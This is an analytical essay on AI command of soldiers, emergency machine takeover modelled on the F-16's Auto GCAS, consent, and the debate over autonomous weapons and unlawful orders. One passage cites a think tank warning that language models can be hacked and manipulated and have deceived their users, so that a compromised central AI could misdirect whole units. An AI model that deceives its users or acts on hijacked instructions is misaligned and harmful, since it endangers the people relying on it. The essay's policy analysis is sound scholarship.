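Putting an AI in command might also reduce public trust. In the 2024 podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed how people under occupation would see such an army. Sparrow imagined asking a soldier at a checkpoint why he was there and hearing, "A computer told me to be here." He thought this would do a lot of damage, though he allowed that better targeting might win some people over by sparing civilians. Recruits might object too. Sparrow has asked why anyone would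 join up to be "fodder for the machines". Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, said his research with Sparrow found that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare. Henschke cautioned that people's trust in a system does not show that the system deserves it.

### Where Scharre and Sparrow disagree

Sparrow and Henschke were answering Scharre, who had popularized the idea of the centaur. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, expected people to stay in command of the mission while machines took over many tasks. He called machine intelligence "brittle", meaning it can beat people at a narrow task but fail badly outside it. His model was "advanced chess", which Garry Kasparov started after losing to IBM's Deep Blue. Each human player used a chess program, and the pairs played better than humans or programs alone.

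That example was out of date by the time Scharre debated Sparrow in the US Army War College's *AI* (2023), the podcast episode quoted earlier. Scharre said that chess programs had become so strong that a human partner only gets in the way. He also agreed that physical tasks are very hard for machines, which is the premise of the minotaur argument. But he did not accept that machines should therefore command. He said that war gives an opponent far more ways to cheat than chess does, and that some tasks might belong to humans even if machines do them better.

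Sparrow made concessions as well. He did not expect every team to be a minotaur, and he said that whether a team qualifies depends on how much of the system one looks at. An Uber driver takes orders from an algorithm, but people run the company. In the same way, an AI might direct a squad while human officers direct the AI. He also firmly opposed letting a machine decide to start a war, and in the 2024 podcast he added that "Win this war" is not the kind of instruction to give an AI. Henschke, in the same conversation, thought AI was more likely to make strategic decisions than decisions about whether to kill a particular person. If both are right, armies will be most tempted to use AI for strategic decisions, which is where Sparrow least wants it.

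Scharre and Sparrow still differ over how much choice armies have. Scharre notes that China and the United States use facial recognition very differently, so having a technology does not determine how a country uses it. He also thinks armies adopt AI slowly. In 2023 he estimated that AI received about 1 percent of the US defence budget, although a former defence secretary had called it his top priority. Sparrow thinks competition and habit will matter more than policy. He expects moral objections to be hard to sustain if an enemy commits fully to AI command and it works. He also thinks staff who use a chatbot for routine letters may come to depend on it before anyone has decided they should.

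Going back to human command might also be difficult. Sparrow doubts that human generals would keep their skills if they never fought real wars. Lushenko described a War College exercise in which one group of students planned without AI, another used it to check for anything they had missed, and a third used it from the start. The staff concluded that students needed their own experience to recognise when the AI's output was nonsense. An army that gave its junior officers' planning to software would remove the work that gives them that experience.

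Since then, Scharre's forecast has moved closer to Sparrow's. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described a possible tipping point, perhaps several decades away, at which combat becomes too fast for people to control. Humans would then be like coaches on the sideline, able to change the general instructions but not intervene in the play. He draws the opposite conclusion from this, however, because nobody can suspend a war the way a stock exchange can suspend trading when algorithms cause a sudden crash. He thinks human control probably has value even if AI becomes better at the thinking. People can also act on vague orders such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war", and he is not sure that AI systems would understand the consequences as people do.

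Recent AI provides evidence for both sides. CNAS (2026), the think tank where Scharre works, says that AI could dramatically change the speed and scale of thinking in war, which supports Sparrow's forecast. It also warns that large language models are open to hacking and manipulation and have deceived their own users. A hacker who got into a central AI could give orders to all the soldiers, while hacking a headset could mislead one.

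### If robots catch up

The argument assumes that robots will keep lagging behind. In the 2023 debate, Sparrow's example of a task no robot could do was going over to a wastepaper basket and emptying it. By 2025, developers had shown robots tidying unfamiliar rooms, though slowly and with mistakes. In Ukraine, wheeled and tracked robots were carrying supplies to the front and bringing wounded soldiers back, and some carried machine guns.

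These vehicles weaken the premise, but mainly for transport. Most are driven by a person over a radio link, so they spare a soldier the dangerous journey but still depend on human judgement. In Scharre's terms they are centaurs. Driving along a track is also much easier than climbing a broken staircase or reloading a gun in the mud. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* cites the military analyst Jack Watling on the complexity of moving on foot over varied and uncertain ground, and argues that autonomous systems are unlikely to match infantry squads at it in the foreseeable future. Sparrow, too, thought infantry combat would stay human for a long time. The premise would fail if robots could clear buildings and keep guns firing for days without human help, but robots that carry supplies are far from being able to do that.

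If robots did reach that point, the reasons for letting an AI direct soldiers would become reasons to replace them. An AI that sent a robot through the door instead of a soldier would be just as fast and would risk nobody on its own side. Armies might still hesitate. Sparrow used to ask enthusiasts for autonomy whether they would build their next submarines with no room for a crew, and few said they would.

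Sparrow and Henschke mention better robots as a way to avoid minotaur warfare, but they see two difficulties. First, the software that lets a robot cope with rubble and surprise might also make an AI a better commander. Second, robots under an AI's command would be autonomous weapons, so using them in place of soldiers would leave more decisions about killing to machines. If it is wrong for a machine to send soldiers into danger, they argue, it is hard to explain why a machine may decide which enemies to kill, even if no soldiers are under its command.

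### Why the argument stops at orders

In all of Sparrow and Henschke's examples, people move their own bodies. The warehouse worker walks to the shelf, the driver steers and the gun crew lifts the shell. People remain in these jobs because they can see, balance and handle objects better than robots can. A machine that took over a soldier's limbs would lose that advantage. It would have to find each foothold itself, which robots do badly, while carrying a person.

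Software good enough to walk a soldier's body across rubble could probably walk a robot across it too, without exposing a soldier to injury. Armies would then have less need to send soldiers at all, so the premise that makes machine direction attractive is also an argument against bodily control in ordinary combat. If robots still move badly, soldiers should control their own movements.

Computer games provide one argument the other way. In the US Army War College debate, Scharre described AI players of the strategy game StarCraft II that were almost invincible in small fights because their units could dodge enemy fire. Their developers had to slow them down to make the games fair. But a unit in a game moves the instant the AI orders it to, whereas a soldier has to hear the order, understand it and start running. Controlling the soldier's muscles directly would remove some of that delay.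 The muscle-stimulation experiments described earlier suggest this would gain little at present, since they saved a fraction of a second on a single finger tap, and dodging gunfire takes the whole body.

The duty to protect soldiers also applies to an unconscious soldier, who cannot follow any order, however good. The argument about robots does not extend to this case, and Sparrow and Henschke do not discuss it.

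## The case for machine takeover only when a soldier is incapacitated

Since late 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried software that can take control from a pilot who has blacked out. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls the aircraft out of a dive when it is about to hit the ground. Although it moves the aircraft rather than the pilot's limbs, it is the closest working precedent for emergency takeover, because the pilot is inside the machine and may be unconscious throughout.

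Fighter pilots often die by flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Some pilots lose track of which way is up or concentrate too hard on a target. Others pass out in a tight turn, when a force several times that of gravity (several "G") drains blood from the brain. *Incidence of G-Induced Loss of Consciousness and Almost Loss of Consciousness* (2017) surveyed Royal Air Force aircrew, and 120 of the 809 who replied said they had passed out this way at least once. Only about a third of the aircrew replied, so the true share could be quite different.

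Engineers first tried warnings. The F-16 had six warning systems before Auto GCAS, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Unconscious pilots could not respond to warnings, and conscious pilots got so many premature ones that they ignored them or switched the systems off.

### How Auto GCAS works

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, satellite navigation and motion sensors show where the aircraft is on that map. The software scans the ground ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points. It also keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now. As long as that path clears the profile, the software does nothing. The recovery starts as soon as the predicted path touches the profile, as Thuloweit explains in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

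Pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, for instance to fire at a target, so a dive alone is no reason to take over. The software has to calculate whether a pull-up would still succeed. When almost no margin is left, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 G until clear of the terrain, and returns control to the pilot. According to Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, it usually controls the aircraft for a second or less.

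To decide when Auto GCAS should take over, its developers asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own limit. Pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the resulting "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when a takeover would no longer annoy the pilot and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would clear the ground. The developers set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, which is too late for a person but enough for a computer.

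In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, which is the system's purpose. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source version for other aircraft, shows how this order applies in practice. The software switches itself off if it cannot confirm that its sensors are giving the aircraft's true position in the air, because a pull-up based on bad data could fly the aircraft into the ground.

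Pilots wanted the final say, so an early test team let them override the system completely, but the engineers changed this after testing. Mark Skoog, who worked on the programme, said that an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of height because of a 0.3-second override, according to a safety catalogue kept by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre. Pilots now cannot roll or yaw the aircraft during a recovery, but they can pull up harder than the software does. They can also disengage the system with a switch on the control stick or a hard push.

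### The student pilot who passed out

On 5 May 2016, a student from an allied country was training with the Arizona Air National Guard. He began a hard turn, following his instructor's jet with his eyes. Usually his vision narrowed before he was in danger of passing out, but he told Thuloweit that this time he had no warning.

The student pilot lost consciousness in a turn that reached 8.4 G. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) uses the cockpit recording to describe what followed. The F-16 fell from 17,000 feet at full power, with its nose 55 degrees below the horizon, while the instructor called "recover" over the radio. At about 8,700 feet and 650 knots, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and began to pull up. By Shapiro's account, the jet dropped below 4,400 feet before climbing. The instructor's voice woke the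 student, who was confused for about a second, then saw the ground and pulled up too, after Auto GCAS had already started the recovery.

He could easily have woken too late. StatPearls, a medical reference work, cites an analysis of 760 such blackouts in which people took an average of 10.4 seconds to regain consciousness, and as long as 38. At 650 knots and 55 degrees nose down, an aircraft descends roughly 900 feet per second, so it would descend about 9,000 feet during an average blackout.

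NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese pilot blacked out in December 2025 in an F-16V without Auto GCAS. The jet fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before another pilot's radio calls roused him. Taiwan has ordered the system, but its older F-16s have partly analogue flight controls, and adapting them has taken years.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the anti-crash system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the company gave the same count when it announced that Israel would install the system. This is the manufacturer's figure, but it is in line with an earlier count by AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft up to July 2020. The 13 pilots include some who were awake but disoriented, so fewer than 13 were unconscious. The F-35 has had the system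 since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will add it to two more types of jet.

### Why pilots came to accept it

Pilots fiercely resisted Auto GCAS at first, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation to air safety investigators. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots to find out what had changed their minds. The main reason was that the system did not take over unnecessarily. The pilots also liked that it was reliable, that it pulled up the way they would have, and that two arrows on the display moved together as a takeover approached. Test pilots know the system far better than most of its users, but they also had plenty of chances to see it fail. It made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in the main test programme.

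Pilots also give up very little to Auto GCAS. It serves one purpose, which practically every pilot shares, and it takes control for a few seconds at most. It never fires a weapon or chooses a target.

Most importantly, the system reacts to the coming crash, so it can rescue an unconscious pilot without having to work out what is wrong. The right response is the same pull-up whether the pilot is unconscious, dizzy, looking the wrong way, or wide awake and half a second from the point of no return.

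Engineers have tried to detect incapacitation directly, with less success. Van Patten, in *A Methodology for the Reduction of False Alarm Rates*, wrote that a monitor for pilots would need to be as close to 100 percent reliable as possible and barely noticeable to the pilot. More recently, Ohrui, Iino and Kuramoto trained a program to predict blackouts from a person's age, height and weight, the G-force and the oxygen in the blood supplying the brain. Its predictions were right about 65 percent of the time.

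### Why a suit would have to diagnose the soldier

A powered suit on the ground has no trigger as clear as the approaching terrain that activates Auto GCAS. Suppose a soldier is lying still in a field under fire. The suit should perhaps carry her to cover if she is unconscious, but standing her up could get her killed if she is awake and hiding. The suit therefore has to detect whether she is conscious, whereas Auto GCAS would respond the same way whether or not the pilot was conscious.

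A suit also has no manoeuvre that is always safe. A fighter jet can avoid the ground by climbing, so Auto GCAS needs only one recovery. The FAA VAIL Project notes that slower aircraft, which climb less well, need at least three: straight up, climbing left and climbing right. A suit would have to choose among many routes, any of which might lead towards the enemy.

Unconsciousness is hard to detect reliably because it is rare. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that one soldier becomes incapacitated for every 10,000 hours of wear, added up across all soldiers. A detector catches 99 percent of these cases and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 hours in which the soldier is fine. It would give about ten false alarms for every real case it caught.

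Over 10,000 soldier-hours, there is one real case, and the detector will almost certainly catch it. There are also 9,999 normal hours, which produce about ten false alarms. If *p* is the chance of incapacitation in an hour, *s* the share of real cases caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of takeovers that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

= 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.0009999) ≈ 0.09

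Only about 9 percent of takeovers would be correct. In the rest, the suit would take control of a soldier's body while the soldier was resting, aiming or keeping still on purpose. A brigade of 4,000 soldiers wearing the suits all day would have about ten real cases and 96 false takeovers.

The detector already catches nearly all real cases, so making takeovers more accurate would mainly require reducing false alarms. For half of the takeovers to be correct, the detector could give only about one false alarm in 10,000 hours, and for 99 percent to be correct, only one in a million hours. An army could instead switch the detector on only during heavy fighting. If one soldier in 100 became incapacitated each hour, about 91 percent of the original detector's takeovers would be correct. But running, explosions and loose sensors would probably cause more false alarms in battle, when a false takeover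 is most dangerous.

A simpler way to reduce false alarms is for the suit to vibrate and wait ten seconds for a word or a squeeze of the hand before it moves. If 99 percent of conscious soldiers answered in time, false alarms would fall to about one in every 100,000 soldier-hours, and about 91 percent of takeovers would be correct even at the original rate of incapacitation. Auto GCAS has no time to wait for an answer, but a suit often would. The delay could still be fatal under accurate fire, and soldiers concentrating on a fight might miss the signal.

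False alarms are a problem even for systems that look for a coming crash. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested a version for light aircraft. It prevented 98.45 percent of crashes in simulations, but when they ran it on records of more than 8,000 real flights that had ended safely, they found it might have taken over in about a third, often near runways. Light aircraft come close to the ground whenever they land, and practice landings can look like an approaching crash. The developers can reduce these false alarms by making the software wait longer, but then it will prevent fewer crashes. Soldiers lie down, sleep and freeze as a normal part of their work, so a suit's designers would face the same trade-off.

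### Robots that carry the wounded and machines that treat them

Today's evacuation robots don't have to diagnose the casualty because people are involved. With the remotely driven vehicles used in Ukraine, the casualty climbs on or someone lifts him on, and the operator drives the vehicle back. He can lie flat, as on a stretcher, which avoids the dangers of being walked upright in a suit.

These vehicles have brought wounded soldiers out of places where drones could easily have targeted a stretcher team. However, successful rescues do not show how often such missions fail. A fair comparison with stretcher teams would also have to count the vehicles that lost contact, got stuck or came under attack with someone aboard. An unconscious soldier who is alone is harder to rescue this way because nobody is there to load him. A suit's only real advantage is that he would already be wearing it, and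 a robot that could lift a limp person gently would remove that advantage.

Automated resuscitation intervenes more directly in the body. A closed-loop system measures something about the patient, compares it with a target, and adjusts the treatment accordingly. For a soldier who has lost blood, the machine might measure blood pressure and control a pump that delivers fluid. The pump speeds up if the pressure is below the target and slows as the pressure approaches it. A similar loop can adjust the dose of a drug that narrows the blood vessels.

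Anaesthetists have tried such controllers on patients during surgery, and in small trials the controllers kept blood pressure near its target more consistently than staff adjusting the dose by hand. Research on severe bleeding has relied more on animals and simulated patients. An operating theatre is also a much easier setting than a battlefield, because the sensors stay in place and a surgeon can find and close the wound. If a cuff slips on the battlefield, the machine may register a false drop in pressure and pump in fluid the patient does not need. Even with accurate readings, raising the pressure before the bleeding has stopped can dislodge a clot and worsen the bleeding. Medics therefore often aim for a lower pressure than normal, and someone has to choose that target.

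As with the evacuation robots, a person normally decides that the patient needs help and connects the machine, which then controls a pump for as long as the medic wants. An army could adopt both technologies without solving the false-takeover problem, and could try them long before it had a suit that walked by itself.

### Agreeing to rescue in advance

An unconscious soldier cannot agree to machine control, but could have agreed earlier. Pilots in the student's squadron learn what Auto GCAS does, and their pre-take-off checklist includes making sure it is on. They can also turn it off. When the student passed out, the aircraft took control in a way he had known about and could have refused an hour before.

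Soldiers could agree to a suit's rescue mode in much the same way. The agreement would have to be specific, since a soldier might accept being carried to the nearest cover but not being walked two kilometres with a possible spinal injury. It should also cover who chooses the route and how the soldier can withdraw consent. Doctors treat unconscious strangers on the assumption that they would want to live. This supports rescue even without a signed form, but much less so if the suit has a fair chance of breaking the wearer's neck.

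The weak point in the argument from consent is that soldiers take orders. If a sergeant tells the squad to switch on rescue mode, a private who objects may have a formal right to refuse but be unable to use it in practice. Armies already require soldiers to wear helmets and accept vaccinations, and they could defend a compulsory rescue mode on similar grounds if it clearly saved lives. That defense would rest on the benefit to the soldier, so armies should not call it consent. If the device is new and risky, soldiers should be able to opt out without being penalized.

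Consent also has to cover what happens when the soldier wakes up. Auto GCAS returns control once the aircraft is safe, whether or not the pilot has regained consciousness, and it keeps checking the terrain so it can take over again. The suit could similarly lay the soldier down and release the limbs once it reached cover. It would be harder to know what the suit should do if the soldier woke on the way, because someone with a head injury may be confused for many minutes and may fight the suit without understanding what is happening.

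The F-16's engineers blocked small movements that could ruin the recovery but kept a switch that turned the system off. A suit could likewise ignore a twitch or a convulsion, but stop and lower the soldier if he used a release or clearly told it to stop. Sometimes it would obey a confused soldier and leave him in danger. Otherwise, though, the machine would decide when a conscious person's refusal counts, and a soldier who had agreed to be rescued if he fell unconscious would not have agreed to that.

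### Where rescue ends

A soldier's advance consent can justify letting a machine move his body, because he takes the main risk. But he cannot consent on behalf of the people it might shoot, such as a farmer in the next field, so his consent cannot justify letting it fire. If the suit fires after he has passed out, the machine or whoever controls it decided to use force, and his earlier consent does not show that the target was lawful.

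For this reason, the narrow case for takeover covers carrying, sheltering and treating the soldier, but not fighting. Rescue and fighting are not always easy to separate. A suit that cannot reach cover under machine-gun fire might save its wearer by firing back. Moving an unconscious soldier to block a doorway would involve no shooting, but it would use his body for the battle without helping him. A better test is whether the machine is acting for the soldier's safety and without using force against anyone. Under that test, the suit may not fire back even when firing would probably save him, so some soldiers will die who might have lived. Whether the enemy may attack a soldier while his suit carries him away is a separate legal question.

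### Whether the exception would widen

Critics of the narrow position can argue that it would not stay narrow. An army that had spent heavily on rescue suits would have good reason to use them for more. The suit that carried a soldier to cover could keep him at his post for another ten minutes, then hold his rifle steady, then fire it, and no single step would look very large. According to NLR's catalogue, savings on lost aircraft finally convinced the Pentagon to adopt Auto GCAS, and a suit that kept fighting might look like an even better investment than one that only rescued the soldier.

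Automatic collision avoidance has widened in scope. After ground collisions, AFRL turned to collisions in the air. The newer system chooses from nine possible manoeuvres, and the aircraft exchange signals to agree on which way each will go. AFRL has also combined the two systems. The lack of a suitable data link then delayed the combined system, but that is a technical obstacle, not evidence of restraint. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) studies how pilots should divide their attention when a "tactical autopilot" manoeuvres a crewed fighter in combat.

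This history supports the objection less than it first seems to. Avoiding another aircraft has the same purpose as avoiding the ground, and the newer system still intervenes only at the last moment. The tactical autopilot is a bigger change, but it is meant for pilots who are awake and busy with other tasks, and it did not grow out of an exception for unconscious ones. Armies that want machines to fly in combat can pursue that openly, whether or not they have installed a rescue system. Banning rescue systems would therefore do little to stop them, and pilots whom those systems could save would die.

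It would be more worrying if the definition of "incapacitated" widened. Lockheed Martin says that Auto GCAS protects pilots who are distracted or overloaded as well as those who are unconscious. That breadth is harmless in an aircraft about to crash, but in a suit it would let the machine take over a soldier who was exhausted, frightened or slow to obey. A commander might sincerely believe that a soldier who froze under fire was unable to act when the soldier was in fact refusing to go on, and the exception would then be used to overrule someone who could still refuse.

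A written rule gives only limited protection against this, since an army can rewrite it in the middle of a war. Software limits are not much harder to change. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes Auto GCAS on newer F-16s as "purely a software update", and an update could add functions to a suit just as easily. Designers can make such changes more difficult by building the limits into the hardware. A rescue suit could have no electrical connection to the weapon and a grip that releases the rifle when the motors take over. Its rescue motors could run on a small separate battery that lasts only long enough to reach cover. An army could still remove these limits, but it would have to rebuild every suit it owned.

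## The case for keeping decisions with humans

Under the rule that only people should decide to use force, a suit may carry its wearer to cover but may not fire his rifle. Defenders of this rule appeal to the law of war and to the dignity of the people whom a machine kills or uses. They doubt that soldiers under military discipline can freely agree to let a machine move them, and they want soldiers to be able to refuse unlawful orders. They also fear what a ruler could do with forces that never refuse orders. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others, and they do not all apply to the same machines.

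### A judgement that someone has to make

Suppose an officer wants to destroy an ammunition truck parked beside a clinic. Under the rule of proportionality, he has to estimate how many patients and staff the explosion would kill, then judge whether that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the truck. Software could help with the estimate and might well do it better than he could alone. But no treaty sets the number of deaths that would be excessive. The law leaves that judgement to the attacker, on the assumption that the attacker is a person who can understand the duty and answer for breaching it.

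Schwarz and Renic (2025) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that the law of war was written for human beings, faults included, and that killing has a moral meaning only for humans. A machine cannot grasp that meaning, so they think nobody should let it decide whether to attack a particular target.

Schwarz and Renic were answering Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law. Heller (2023) argued that critics compare machines with a soldier who does not exist, one who sees accurately, reasons well and never acts out of fear or anger. In his reply to them, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) added that most of the law of war works by simple rules about visible things. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he does not intend to fight. A soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands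 or waves a white flag. Heller thinks soldiers can follow these rules because they do not have to read minds, and that machines may eventually follow them better.

Under Heller's standard, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon would comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers would. He expects weapons to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a city. He also accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

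Schwarz and Renic reply that Heller's evidence for the machines is thin. One of his figures, a detection rate of nearly 95 percent for hidden weapons, came from a company's promotional video for a scanner meant for places like shopping malls. Heller concedes that such claims need scepticism but points out that his critics offer no evidence that soldiers do better.

Heller makes the stronger argument about uniforms and white flags. The truck beside the clinic is a harder case for him, because camera images can't settle what counts as excessive. He could answer that people make that judgement in advance, when they program the weapon and decide what it may attack. An essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law takes a similarly broad view of human control, treating it as all the structures people create to manage war.

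An officer could set a limit in the morning on how many civilian deaths an attack on a truck may risk. By noon, a school class may have taken shelter in a nearby clinic, or the truck may be carrying the enemy's last shells. Either change could make that limit wrong. Rules set in advance can help, but someone must still be able to reconsider them when the facts change.

### Machines that do not panic or take revenge

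The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks human nature is the main obstacle to obeying the law of war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property needlessly. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Fifty-five percent of soldiers and 40 percent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be worse.

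Arkin gives several reasons why a robot might do better:

- It has no life to protect, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
- Designers can leave out the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement.
- It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.
- It need not force new information to fit what it already expects.

His example of the last fault is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system showed it climbing.

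Even some opponents of these weapons accept part of this argument. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, wrote the report that brought the subject to the Human Rights Council. According to a summary by Stop Killer Robots (2013), which campaigns for a ban, he acknowledged that robots would not act out of revenge, panic or prejudice, and would not torture or rape.

Arkin concludes that there might be a moral duty to use robots if they came to obey the law better than soldiers do. But in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he says this will happen "not soon and not easily", and then only in narrow situations where robots work alongside human soldiers. His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, and said elsewhere that he would not oppose a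 ban if robots proved unable to reduce civilian casualties.

Much of his argument also depends on there being no one inside the robot. A robot can wait for a figure in a window to shoot first because only equipment is at risk. An AI directing a squad would risk a soldier's life by waiting, so it would have the same reason to shoot early that soldiers have now. The soldier carrying out its orders would still be frightened and angry. If the AI controlled his body, he could not act on his anger, but his life would still be at risk.

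Not all atrocities start with anger or panic. Arkin's own list of reasons for killing civilians includes genocide, punishing a population and gaining a strategic advantage. He says these ways of thinking are alien to AI and will probably remain so. But a commander who thinks that way could order the killing of civilians, and an obedient machine would carry it out.

One of Arkin's proposals avoids all these problems. He suggests that machines could watch for abuses by either side and report them, and that soldiers might behave better if they knew machines were watching. Few of the soldiers and marines in the survey said they would report a comrade, so this could do a lot of good without giving a machine authority over anyone.

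### Dignity

In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) granted that robots would not rape or take revenge, but held that they "should not have the power of life and death over human beings". Heyns (2017) later called killing by such machines "death by algorithm". The argument is that when a machine selects and kills a man, nobody has considered whether he in particular should die, and he has no one to appeal to. Campaigners still use this argument. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations warned of harm to human dignity as well as to civilians in a joint statement calling for treaty negotiations.

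An essay in Defense One (2015) objects that dignity is a vague and disputed idea, and that people often give some of it up for security, as in airport searches. Ordinary weapons raise another problem, because a gunner who shells a map reference has not considered each person there either. Schwarz and Renic answer that even then, a human understands what it means to kill and can take responsibility for it. That is true, but it makes no difference to the person under the shell unless it leads the gunner to hold fire, so this part of the dignity argument depends on the soldier's ability to refuse.

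Heller asks what the moral argument against using machines would be if their mistakes killed fewer civilians than soldiers' mistakes do. He thinks rejecting them on principle would then be wrong, because real people would die for the sake of the principle. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016), written before his work on minotaur teams, argues that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban. Dignity is a good reason to prefer human decisions when machines and soldiers would do about equally well, or when nobody knows which would do better, but it is much harder to defend as a reason to accept many more civilian deaths.

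Machine control of a soldier's body also raises a problem of dignity. Soldiers ordered to hold a bridge serve someone else's plan, and their commander may expect most of them to die, but they still hold the bridge themselves. They know why they are holding it, they aim their own rifles, and one of them may see a better way to do it. If motors locked their legs to keep them there, the army would be using them much as it uses sandbags. This would be even clearer if a suit kept an unconscious soldier upright and firing, because he would supply only a body for the enemy to shoot at.

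The soldier's own wishes matter, though. He might sincerely have wanted his suit to go on covering his friends' retreat if he passed out. Using him that way would serve a purpose of his own, which makes it harder to say that the army had treated him merely as a tool. But his agreement would do nothing for the people he shot, and it is unclear whether an army could trust that he gave it freely.

### Whether soldiers can freely agree

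Brain implants and muscle stimulators would start as experiments. Moulin (2021), in *Doctors Playing Gods?*, finds that no treaty deals expressly with experiments to enhance human abilities, but that existing law limits them. Human rights law permits an experiment only if the person freely consents and the risk is proportionate to the benefit. The law of war is stricter about civilians and prisoners of war, allowing doctors to experiment on them only when the patient's health requires it.

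Even when soldiers are healthy, it is hard to justify the risk of brain surgery by its benefit to them. A paralysed patient might accept the surgery for the chance to move a hand again, but a soldier who can already move both hands takes the same risk while most of the benefit goes to the army.

Free consent is even harder in an organisation whose members must follow orders. In 1943 the US Navy tested mustard gas on its own sailors. The United States has since introduced protections. Under an Army regulation that Moulin cites, military personnel may not be punished for declining to take part in research. When a study carries more than a low risk, officers must stay out of the room while soldiers decide, and an independent ombudsman may oversee the process. Efthimios Parasidis, whom Moulin also cites, thinks the law should go further and treat service members as a group vulnerable to coercion,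 as it already treats prisoners.

These protections cover research, but soldiers have much less choice about standard equipment and medicine. In 1999 a US Marine who refused the anthrax vaccine got 30 days in jail and a bad conduct discharge. An implant could become standard once it had passed its trials, and a soldier who could have declined it during the trials might then face a court martial for declining it. In a 2020 opinion, France's defence ethics committee said that commanders may sometimes impose an enhancement without prior consent, provided they inform the soldier of the risks. It did not specify which situations would justify this.

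The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that soldiers can legitimately accept a risk of death in research on biological threats, because they legitimately accept that risk in combat and biological weapons threaten national security just as armies do. If he is right, it is hard to see why soldiers could not also legitimately agree to have electrodes in their brains.

A soldier whose arm a machine is moving may be unable to stop, whereas a soldier under fire can, even if he goes to prison for it. Bodily control therefore differs from combat in more than the amount of risk. The Nuremberg Code, which judges drew up after trying Nazi doctors, gives the subject of an experiment the right to end it if he feels he cannot go on. A device that overpowered its wearer would leave him unable to use that right. Afina (2019) argues in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*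 that military brain-machine interfaces need a similar safeguard, with users able to override the device unconditionally whenever they think it necessary.

A soldier who gives up the override agrees to obey orders that nobody has given yet. Some of them might be unlawful, and he has no right to promise in advance to obey those. This is true even if he sincerely wants to give up the override. A soldier who was afraid of running away and leaving his squad exposed might choose a suit that would hold him at his post, and people do sometimes bind themselves in this way.

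### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

Soldiers must obey lawful orders but refuse manifestly unlawful ones, which are orders that any ordinary soldier could see were illegal. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists the duty to refuse as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

A well-known statement of the rule came out of a massacre in Israel. On 29 October 1956, the Israeli border police imposed a curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border, at such short notice that many people were still at work in the fields. The police had orders to shoot anyone outside after five o'clock. At Kafr Qasim, one platoon killed nearly fifty villagers who were returning home unaware of the curfew. Commanders in several neighbouring villages had the same order but let people through. An Israeli military court later convicted eight of the policemen, holding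 that some orders are so plainly illegal that it is as if a black flag were flying over them.

Villagers outside Kafr Qasim survived because each commander had to decide for himself whether to shoot. If one program had controlled every platoon, they would all have acted the same way. That could have saved the people of Kafr Qasim or killed hundreds more in the other villages.

Relying on soldiers to refuse unlawful orders would be unwise. The platoon at Kafr Qasim obeyed, and in Arkin's survey more than a quarter of soldiers said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do, despite their training. Software that checked each order against the law might refuse more consistently than people do, though Arkin notes that armies may be reluctant to give robots a right to refuse. A government could also change the software's rules for every unit in one update, whereas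 it would have to persuade or threaten its soldiers. Software that can refuse is therefore worth having alongside soldiers who can refuse, but it is a poor replacement for them.

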